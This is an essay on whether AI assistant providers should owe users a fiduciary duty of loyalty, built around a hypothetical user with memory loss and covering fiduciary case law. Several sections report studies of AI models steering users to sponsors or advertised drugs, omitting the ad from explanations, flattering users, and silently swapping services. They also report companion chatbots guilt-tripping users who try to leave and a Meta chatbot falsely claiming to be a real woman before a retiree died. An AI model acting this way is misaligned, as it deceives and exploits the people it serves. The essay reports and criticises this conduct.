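The remedy helps Ruth little if she has to apply it herself, because she would have to suspect that something was wrong, know the right words and remember them every time. Many of her purchases are also standing orders, for which she sends no message.

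The remedy also assumes that the assistant starts with a fair list of options. When Ruth asks it to "get the week's food", the assistant draws up that list itself. If the provider has already removed the cheaper shops, the table will be neutral but include only expensive ones. Choosing the cheapest acceptable option also makes sense for two nearly identical flights, but it could be a bad way to choose shoes or hearing aids.

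A relative or social worker could save the instruction in the assistant's settings, if the assistant allows this, so that Ruth would not need to remember it. These experiments did not test whether a saved instruction still works after weeks of conversation, or after the provider changes its own instructions.

### Drug ads that the model happens to read

In the flight experiments, the company asks the model to promote flights. Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues showed in *Ad-verse Effects*, published in The Lancet Digital Health in November 2026, that an ad can influence a model without any such request. According to Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians, sometimes alone and sometimes with a real, clearly labeled drug ad just before the case.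 Only the ad changed, so this was a paired test, which compares answers to the same request with one factor changed.

The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from zero to 100%.

The French-language summary *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) reports that ads influenced AI models' medication recommendations, even though the ads described the product and did not ask the model to recommend it. The effect was more than 20 percentage points in the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points in OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect.

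The ads mostly shifted the models' choice among medically acceptable treatments, so a doctor who read a single answer would find nothing wrong with it. They did not clearly lead the models to recommend unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. In a subset of answers in which the models explained their choice, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. Patients could still lose money if the advertised drug costs more, but the researchers did not measure costs, prescriptions or health.

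The comparison without the ad is essential, because models can favour a drug that nobody has paid to promote. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in which five models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. So if Ruth's assistant suggests an expensive brand of painkiller, an ad may not be the cause.

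Whether this happens in a real product depends partly on how the provider builds it. If a separate program adds the ad below a finished answer, the ad can't have influenced that answer, but it could influence the next one if its text stays in the conversation the model reads. Ads can therefore change answers even when the provider keeps its promise not to sell them, unless it keeps the ads away from the model.

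### Would people notice?

Most people probably wouldn't notice a hidden ad in a chatbot's answer. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that works personalised product ads into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. The participants struggled to spot the ads, and even preferred answers with hidden ads. The quality of the answers didn't give the ads away either, since instructing models to advertise lowered their scores by only about 2% on some standard tests. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin, conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* (2026) that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

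A larger study suggests that a provider that adjusts its product to users' ratings could end up blending ads into its answers without intending to deceive anyone. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 judgments of answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. People tended to like an answer less when the ad was easier to see. When the ad was labelled "Sponsored", their preference shifted towards having it at the end.

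These experiments give some idea of what Ruth would face, although they did not focus on people with cognitive impairment. If ordinary participants miss a hidden ad, she will probably miss it too, so her impairment puts her at little extra disadvantage there. A label helps people who notice it, understand it and remember it when they decide, so it may protect Ruth much less than it protects her neighbours.

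### Do products on sale do this?

The simulations show what models do when given a sales instruction or an ad, but not which companies give such instructions. Researchers wrote the system prompts in the flight experiments, and Maier and colleagues sent their requests directly to the models, without any instructions or filters a finished app adds. Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Encarnación examined ads in ChatGPT itself and found them clearly separate from the answers.

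Ruth's assistant could favour a sponsor even if its system prompt contained no sales instruction, because the company could also build that preference into the model through training. Wu and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that models favour the companies that make them. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, describes a study in which models ranked their owners' AI products about 0.2 places higher than the products' test results justified. In another study, hiring systems favoured options associated with their own provider. Seven coding models systematically preferred certain providers, though not necessarily their own makers, and in some cases a model replaced a service the user had specified without telling the user. The review also identified two consumer health studies that looked for commercial patterns, and neither demonstrated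 systematic steering. A preference for the owner's products may also come from the training text rather than a commercial decision.

Newer models are not reliably better. In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger Claude and Gemini models treated customers much better than smaller ones did, but larger Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models treated them worse. Qwen3.6, released in April 2026 and one of the newest models in the replication, recommended the expensive flight 73% of the time. In the drug-ad study, which used models from February 2026, results differed sharply between providers. A good result for one company's assistant therefore doesn't show that another's can be trusted, and each new version needs its own test.

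In the flight and drug tests, the model only made a recommendation, which a person could have refused. Ruth's assistant also places the order. Her situation is most like the coding tests in which models replaced a service without telling the user, but programmers can find the change by reading the code, while Ruth would have to notice it in her groceries.

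## Do assistants keep lonely or impaired users talking and paying?

Several companion apps try to keep users talking after they say goodbye, and their methods work on ordinary adults. Researchers know less about general assistants like Ruth's, and they have measured time and attachment far more often than spending. Providers that depend on ads or subscriptions can profit from users' time and attachment.

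### How training rewards flattery

An assistant can become clingy without anyone instructing it to. Companies usually train a model by showing people several answers to the same message and adjusting the model towards the answers those people prefer. Later they may run an A/B test, in which they give two versions of the product to randomly chosen users and keep the one that scores better. Suppose a widow says good night, and one version replies "good night" while the other asks what her husband used to cook on Sundays. If the company scores the versions by minutes of use, it will keep the second, even if nobody there has read the conversation or wishes her any harm.

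OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, but it involved users' approval rather than minutes of use. An update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update after three days. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, according to a company statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it anyway because it did well in A/B tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

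Lange writes that a company can train on satisfaction scores, engagement metrics or signals of user benefit. For Ruth, signals of benefit might be whether her bills were paid on time and whether she took the right tablets. These signals create no conflict of interest. Engagement metrics tied to revenue always create one, and satisfaction scores do so only if the company knows they are flawed and chooses not to fix them in order to protect engagement. By this standard, the GPT-4o update looks like poor judgment rather than disloyalty, since OpenAI relied on ratings and withdrew the update within days.

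Benefit is also the hardest of the three to measure. The company can record ratings and minutes right away, but it may take months to find out whether the evening talks leave Ruth better off. Even a well-meaning company can end up training on ratings or minutes because those are the data it has.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

A companion app has a good time to intervene when a user tries to leave, and many users say goodbye first. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of them. Among the longest conversations, more than half included one.

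The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges before sending a prewritten line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently checked each reply for emotional manipulation, such as guilt about leaving early, claims to be hurt, or hints of something still to come. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31%.

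The audit can't show why the apps reply this way. Character.ai's users create many of its characters themselves, and a model that imitates romantic fiction might beg people to stay without being instructed to. But the companies could find these replies as easily as the researchers did, and Flourish shows that a companion app can do without them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines from the real apps, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read such a reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

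| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers' analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply. Of these participants, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, including one who assured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

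A company that fears losing customers has a reason to avoid the cruder lines, but not "one more thing", which kept people talking longest without making them any more inclined to quit. That line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long friendship.

Eighty extra seconds is not much, and most people would presumably learn that the "one more thing" is rarely worth hearing. But Ruth may not remember hearing the same hint yesterday. De Freitas and colleagues did not study people with memory problems, and they deliberately excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT. They also did not measure whether people who stayed longer paid more.

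### Does all this talking make people lonelier?

Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to say which comes first. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, researchers from MIT and OpenAI (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants who talked longest ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could explain both the loneliness and the long chats.

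The researchers did assign the form of the chatbot at random, and the form affected how long people used it. Participants spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with a neutral voice and 6.2 with an emotionally expressive one. Speech is slower than reading, which may explain some of the gap between text and voice, but not the gap between the two voices.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. They created these versions with steering vectors, which directly adjust a model's internal activity. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

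At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet the warmer versions also made people more interested in future AI companionship and sadder when conversations ended, and the effect on sadness grew over the month. Psychologists describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern they know from gambling and drug use. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed that pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

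After the month, the warm versions had not measurably improved people's emotional or social health, and people didn't find them more helpful. Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was not far below that level. Their trial shows that warmth makes people attached, but it can't show whether warmth makes them talk longer, because the researchers set the length of the conversations.

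Giving up AI for a while may slightly reduce loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by a tenth of a standard deviation) and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Most had used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company, and some said they had gone back to asking friends and colleagues for help. Ruth has fewer people to ask, and she could go without groceries if she gave up her assistant for two weeks.

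Flattery may push people the same way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested whether agreeable advice from an AI changes how people feel about those close to them. Participants talked to an AI every other day for three weeks, and the agreeable advice made human company seem like harder work.

Only one of these studies lasted longer than a few weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people. But the second survey measured all three at once, so unhappiness may have led people to keep using the app.

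Other experiments favour companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, but also one in which daily texting with a human peer worked better. Kirk and colleagues also found that people felt better right after talking to a warm model, though the effect faded over the weeks. So the relief is probably real but brief, and still worth having for someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone.

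### Trials with older people and people with dementia

Few trials have studied older people, and hardly any of those tested a modern chatbot. Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, found eight randomised trials, mostly of robots and cognitive training, with 611 participants in all. Together, the trials showed a small reduction in depressive symptoms. Only three measured loneliness, and their combined result is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

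Weaker evidence is more favourable. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, reviewed 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment, only one of which used a large language model. Loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation during the studies, but this before-and-after comparison had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the researchers' attention. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely after two months. Fang and colleagues found the opposite among heavy users in a younger group. Both findings are equally open to other explanations.

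In *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia*, Chan, Ng and Liu (2026) found 40 studies, eight of them randomised. Few measured loneliness, and the reviewers note a lack of adequately sized trials comparing language models with usual care. In one small study, eight people with early-stage dementia had a GPT-4 companion for about a month. They liked the novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*.

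Chan and colleagues also report that language models increased the length of conversations eighteenfold. A therapist might welcome this, since conversation can be part of the treatment, but a provider that sells ads would too. Conversation length alone doesn't establish whether the patient benefited.

### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and declined mentally afterwards. Facebook became his main social outlet, according to a summary on Longreads. He exchanged romantic messages there with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot from Facebook's owner, Meta, based on a persona the company had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports that the chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address.

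According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*, his daughter pleaded with him to stay at home, but he hurried out in the dark to catch a train to New York. He fell in a car park near the station and injured his head and neck. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025 and his death to 28 March.

The chatbot gave the retiree a false reason to travel, though it did not make him fall. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) also reports that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real. The claim that deceived him was therefore within the company's rules, which makes it harder to dismiss as a freak error.

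Longreads presents the story as an example of Meta pursuing engagement at its users' expense. Meta does earn its money from attention, but neither its rule letting chatbots claim to be real nor the chat messages show why the company tolerated such claims. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of the case.

Official figures may not show how often such things happen. The Senate Special Committee on Aging cited Wongbandue's death in its letter to the FTC and noted that the agency's inquiry into companion chatbots had asked companies for data on users aged 25 or older as a single group.

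### When the provider changes the product

A provider can hurt an attached user without manipulating her. In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companion app without disclosing the change, and users reported something like grief. Research cited by Lange found that active users rated their bond with the companion as closer than their bond with their closest human friend, and that the share of posts about mental health in the user community rose roughly fivefold after the update. People who post there are probably more attached than most users, and their posts don't establish that they were ill, but they clearly lost something that mattered to them.

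Lange also points out that a companion talks as if it will always be there, although its provider makes no such promise and may close the service altogether. Ruth can't tell from the friendly voice how long the company intends to keep it running.

Losing a companion can hurt a user even if the companion did them good. In one of the trials that Chan and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave nursing-home residents a companion robot. The residents' symptoms distressed their carers less while the robot was there, but the symptoms returned after the researchers took it away. A company that shuts down a helpful product could have the same effect in thousands of homes at once.

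The provider can also use attachment to charge more. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argues that advertising gives companies a reason to foster emotional dependency, because dependency makes switching harder. The same reasoning applies to prices. If a rival offers an equally good assistant for $20 a month, most customers will leave a provider that raises its price to $30. Ruth may pay the higher price rather than give up the evening talks. This is a prediction from incentives, and the studies of attachment did not test it.

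Attachment also makes a bad product harder to fix. If Ruth's provider discovers that its assistant flatters her, correcting the fault will change the companion she has talked to every evening for a year. Lange describes an imaginary company that makes its assistant push back more for its users' good, even though this lowers engagement, and still upsets people who had built their routines around the old version. A provider that would rather keep the flattery can use the risk of upsetting users as an excuse, and many of its users may agree.

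## What does a duty of loyalty require?

Trustees, company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries, legally bound to act for another's benefit in matters entrusted to them. Their duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own or a third party's interests ahead of the beneficiary's, and their duty of care requires reasonable competence and diligence. English judges treat only loyalty as specifically fiduciary, because many people who are not fiduciaries, such as plumbers and surgeons, also owe a duty of care.

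Ruth's provider can breach its duty of care without breaching its duty of loyalty, and vice versa. If the assistant orders the wrong tablets by mistake, the provider may have been careless but not disloyal. Ordering the right tablets from whichever pharmacy pays the provider most may be disloyal, even if the work is flawless. Care also includes finding things out. Lange argues that a provider fails in its duty of care if it could detect a pattern of harm among its users but doesn't look, even if its decisions turn out well.

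### How the duty arises

Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a recognised role, such as trustee. Others do so by undertaking to manage somebody's affairs solely in that person's interest.

The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025) concerned car buyers who knew little or nothing about the commissions their dealers had taken from lenders for arranging their loans. The court decided that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because they were openly trying to sell cars at a profit and had never promised to set that interest aside. A waiter who recommends a wine is not a fiduciary for much the same reason.

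An undertaking doesn't have to be explicit. Judges look at what a person did, so someone who takes over managing another person's money can have a trustee's duties without having thought about them. The duty may also cover only part of a relationship. Ruth's provider might owe her loyalty when it orders her medicine but not when it talks to her about gardening.

Dependence alone doesn't create a duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft* the judges described vulnerability as a typical consequence of a fiduciary relationship, not its cause, and they cited Canadian and Australian decisions to similar effect. Ruth's failing memory is therefore the main reason she needs protection, but it does little to establish that she is owed it. Lange argues that a provider gives an undertaking when it designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user. It is uncertain whether judges would accept this, so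 suppose that Ruth's provider has explicitly promised her that it will manage her medicines solely in her interest.

### Two strict rules

The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to put itself in a position where its own interest may conflict with its duty. The no-profit rule forbids a fiduciary to profit from its position. The beneficiary's informed consent lifts either rule.

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and its profits, even though the child could not have obtained it. He feared that if trustees could keep such leases, they would seldom renew them for their beneficiaries.

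The House of Lords was stricter with fiduciaries in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966). A family trust owned shares in a badly run company. The trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries learned about the company while acting for the trust, bought control of it with their own money and turned it round. Although they had acted honestly and the trust had also made money, the judges ruled by three to two that they had to give up their profit, less a generous payment for their work.

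### Why harm and bad faith don't matter

These cases seem unfair to honest people. In the UK Supreme Court case *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), people who had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for argued for a softer rule, which would let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without breaching their duty. All seven judges ruled against them. Lord Briggs, who wrote the leading judgment, explained that the existing rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that such an excuse would weaken it.

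A fiduciary cannot defend taking a profit by showing that the beneficiary would have agreed if asked, according to 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025). Showing that the fiduciary acted in good faith and the trust benefited is not a defence either, according to Mondaq's *Fiduciary duty and profits*.

Another reason for strictness is that nobody can reliably tell what influenced a decision. In an 1875 case quoted in *Hopcraft*, a judge wrote of the impossibility of "ever ascertaining the real truth". Asking an AI assistant for its reasons may not help much either. In the drug-ad experiments, most of the explanations researchers examined did not mention the ad.

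The usual remedy for a breach of contract is compensation for loss, but a disloyal fiduciary has to surrender its gain. *Hovenden*, a case from 1900, illustrates the difference. A firm had bought £28,000 of cigars and cigarettes from a seller who secretly paid the firm's buyers 2.5% of the price, or £700. A jury found that the prices were fair and awarded the firm a farthing, a quarter of a penny. The appeal judges awarded it the £700, because they reasoned that a seller willing to pay that much in bribes would have accepted that much less for the goods.

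In *Hovenden* the firm recovered the money from the seller who had paid the commission. Ruth might likewise have a claim against a pharmacy that secretly paid her provider, if the pharmacy knew the provider was acting for her. She would not have to prove a loss, which matters because she might have lost nothing, or a few dollars she could never trace, while the commission is an exact sum in the companies' accounts.

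The judges in *Rukhadze* disagreed about the theory. Lord Leggatt thought fiduciaries must surrender only profits caused by misusing the beneficiary's property, information or opportunities. A pharmacy commission would probably fall under his narrower rule too, since the pharmacy is paying to get Ruth's orders.

Making fiduciaries give up their gains is a weak deterrent if they are rarely caught. Suppose a provider earns $100 in secret commissions and has a one in ten chance of having to give them up. On average it loses $10 and keeps $90, so the scheme is profitable unless legal costs, other penalties or lost customers cancel out that $90. Ruth is unlikely to uncover the scheme herself.

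### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange borrows a sequence of three responses to conflicts of interest from fiduciary doctrine. The fiduciary must eliminate the conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that the competing interest does not shape its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

Suppose a pharmacy pays Ruth's provider $3 for each order. The provider can eliminate this conflict by refusing the money or crediting it to Ruth. It can order her tablets without the commission, so Lange's order doesn't allow it to keep the $3 and use a milder remedy instead.

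Some conflicts are harder to eliminate. A provider that charges a monthly fee has an interest in keeping Ruth as a customer, and it can't run the service without income. To neutralise these conflicts, Lange proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement from those whose design choices affect users. Independent reviewers would check the training against users' interests, and the company would record the reasons for its decisions.

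If every pharmacy paid the same $3 commission, the provider would have no reason to prefer one pharmacy over another, but it would still gain from placing more orders. That incentive matters little for prescription tablets, where the doctor sets the quantity, and more for vitamins.

If a company trains its assistant to increase engagement and can't keep that interest out of the assistant's judgment, Lange's order requires the company to stop the activity. Losing the whole assistant could be worse for Ruth than the conflict, so it matters how narrowly one defines the activity. If the activity is only choosing pharmacies, the provider could stop doing that, send every order to the pharmacy she used before, and carry on with everything else.

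Lange's order is more lenient than the English rules in one respect. Under the English rules, a provider that chooses pharmacies fairly but keeps the $3 has still profited from its position. Neutralising the conflict protects Ruth from bad choices, but the provider still needs her informed consent to keep the money.

### What counts as informed consent

Consent counts only if the fiduciary has disclosed all the material facts, and whoever relies on the consent must prove that disclosure. In an 1873 case, a company director had not disclosed enough when he told his colleagues that he was getting a commission but not that it was much larger than usual. In another case, shipowners knew that a shipbuilder was paying their adviser for each ship, and the amounts were unremarkable, so the adviser did not have to disclose the exact figures.

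What counts as material can depend on who is giving consent. In *Hurstanger*, a 2007 case about an £8,000 loan, the lender's form mentioned that it paid brokers commission "in certain circumstances". The appeal judges thought that such borrowers were likely to be vulnerable and unsophisticated, and would recognise the conflict only if they knew how much the broker was being paid. The Supreme Court later rejected another part of the decision, which had treated a vague warning as enough to avoid liability for bribery.

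By this standard, Ruth would need to know that this pharmacy pays her provider $3 an order and that the payment could affect which pharmacy the assistant chooses. A line in the terms of service about "payments from partners" would not be enough.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Even clear disclosure may not protect the person who receives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers can give worse advice after revealing a conflict. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. Students guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Their advisers were other students who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

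The guessers always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. In one group, a note in large bold type under the advice told the guesser about this incentive. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
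|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but the gap between the advice and the guesses grew by only about $2.50. The guesses became more scattered and clearly less accurate, although their average happened to fall close to the true value. The changes in earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

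The jars were a flawed test because people tended to underestimate their contents, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated or advised on house prices. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to disclose their conflict suggested $255,394.

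*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel less guilty about biased advice once they have warned the other person, and they may exaggerate because they expect that person to discount what they say. A later direct replication of the house-price experiment again found more biased advice after disclosure. It found little or no effect on the accuracy of the people advised, but the combined results of the two studies showed that disclosure left those people financially worse off.

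Warnings may also fail because people can't ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answers up or down. The warnings made no significant difference.

Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow advice they distrust, because they don't want to seem suspicious of the adviser, as Cain and Banker (2020) explain in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*. On a ferry to Connecticut, a man offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery that was worth less on average. When he recommended the lottery, 20% chose it. When he also said he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

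Sah and Feiler (2020) cite three exceptions, studies in which disclosure improved advice. In these studies, advisers could build a reputation, could be punished by advisees, or worked under professional norms of putting clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to see that an adviser was lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional and hard to prove. Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the point applies well to Ruth's assistant, whose choice of pharmacy would usually look reasonable.

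All these advisers were human, so it is unclear how far the results apply to AI assistants. The provider's staff might react as the advisers did, and feel freer to rank the paying pharmacy first once the screen shows a disclosure. Users may also find it awkward to turn down a chatbot's advice. Many participants in the companion-app experiments stayed polite even when the chatbot pressed them not to leave.

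### Consent from someone who forgets

Ruth's diagnosis doesn't automatically prevent her from giving consent. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Retaining it for a short time can be enough, so Ruth might validly agree to the commission on Monday and forget it by Friday.

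Ruth's consent would then be of little use to her. Someone who remembers agreeing to a commission can watch the prices and change her mind, but Ruth can't withdraw consent she doesn't know she gave, and the provider earns $3 on every order. The provider could remind her each time she orders, though she might simply keep saying yes. Lange's duty of candour, which covers what a fiduciary must disclose, also applies to later changes, so the provider would have to tell her if the commission rose to $6.

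Ruth might also misunderstand the payment. If she thinks the $3 is a discount for her, she has agreed to something that isn't happening. A record that she pressed "accept" doesn't prove that the provider explained the payment in a way she could follow. And if refusing means losing the assistant altogether, she may not have much of a choice, even if she fully understands the payment.

If Ruth can no longer decide, someone she appointed under a lasting power of attorney while she still had capacity, or someone appointed by a court, may be able to consent for her. A niece who helps out has this authority only if she has been appointed in one of these ways, and she is then a fiduciary herself. If the provider offers her a free subscription for approving the commission, she has her own conflict of interest.

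The provider can't consent on Ruth's behalf, because it would be approving its own profit. Its assistant shouldn't be able to consent for her either. If Ruth lets the assistant handle forms and it accepts the provider's new terms for her, the provider has in effect made an agreement with itself.

### Ruth's medicine under loyalty, care and contract

Suppose that Ruth hasn't consented to the $3 commission and that her contract promises only to reorder her prescribed medicine. The table shows roughly how the three kinds of duty would apply.

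| What happens | Loyalty | Care | Ordinary contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paying pharmacy is as cheap and reliable as any other | Breach: the provider owes Ruth the $3 | No breach | No breach |
| The paying pharmacy charges $5 more than an equally good one | Breach: Ruth can claim the $3, or her $5 loss if she can prove it | Breach if a competent provider would have found the cheaper one | Probably no breach, since the right tablets arrived |
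| A pharmacy that pays nothing sends the wrong tablets because of the assistant's mistake | No breach | Breach if reasonable checks would have caught it | Probably a breach, unless the terms validly exclude it |

A duty of loyalty adds the most protection when the service looks good. In the first row, Ruth has no complaint under the duty of care or the contract. Without a duty of loyalty, the provider could keep collecting commissions, and could switch her to a more expensive pharmacy that offered it a larger one. But a duty of loyalty wouldn't address the wrong tablets, which could hurt her far more than a $3 commission.

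A better contract could provide much of the protection of a fiduciary duty. If the provider promised to take no commissions, taking one would breach the contract. But Ruth would usually have to show a loss to recover more than a token sum, whereas a fiduciary would owe her the commission itself. Statutes can also help where there is no fiduciary duty. One of the car buyers in *Hopcraft* recovered the commission under consumer credit law.

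### Are fiduciary duties only default contract terms?

Lange notes, without taking a side, that the American legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are default contract terms. On this view, the duties supply the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over them. Nobody can write a contract that covers every decision a trustee might face, so a general duty of loyalty takes the place of a separate clause for each one.

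If this is right, Ruth and her provider could agree to different terms. She might sensibly accept a $3 commission in return for a subscription that costs $5 less, and a rule that stopped her would leave her poorer. English law allows such bargains to some extent. A fiduciary duty has to be consistent with the contract, and precise terms can prevent the duty from arising.

*Rukhadze* fits the theory less well because its strict rule applies even if the beneficiary would have agreed. Easterbrook and Fischel could reply that sensible people would choose this rule in advance to avoid an expensive argument about what they might have agreed to. But the judges in *Hopcraft* treated fiduciary duties as different in kind from contractual ones.

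Ruth's protection depends in practice on how easily the provider can get her to waive the duty. A default duty protects people who notice when a contract changes it and can refuse. If one tap on a screen is enough to waive it, she could lose the protection without knowing she had it.

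## Should the companies behind assistants owe users a duty of loyalty?

The case for a duty of loyalty is strongest when an assistant carries out tasks for someone, as Ruth's does when it orders her medicine. It is weaker, though still reasonable, when the assistant only talks to her. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) states that conversational AI currently carries no fiduciary duty to its users, so an assistant could put an advertiser ahead of a user without her knowledge.

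A provider could take on the duty by promising to act solely in a user's interest, but it has little reason to do so. Several legal scholars would therefore impose the duty on companies that have made no explicit promise. Many of them build on an idea that Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, developed for search engines and social media.

### Balkin's argument

Balkin calls a digital company an information fiduciary if it owes its users care, confidentiality and loyalty because it holds their data and trust. He was not the first to think of online companies this way. Ian Kerr did so in 2001 and Daniel Solove in 2004, as Solove recounts in TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties*. But Balkin's version became the influential one. It first appeared in a blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014), and he filled in the argument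 later:

1. People depend on a company for a service that they can't easily perform for themselves.
2. The company knows a great deal about them, but they know little about how it operates.
3. It could use what it knows to their disadvantage, and they would struggle to notice.
4. They have to trust the company to get the service, and the company encourages them to.
5. Doctors and lawyers are in a similar position, and the law makes them fiduciaries.
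6. The law should therefore make the company a fiduciary too.

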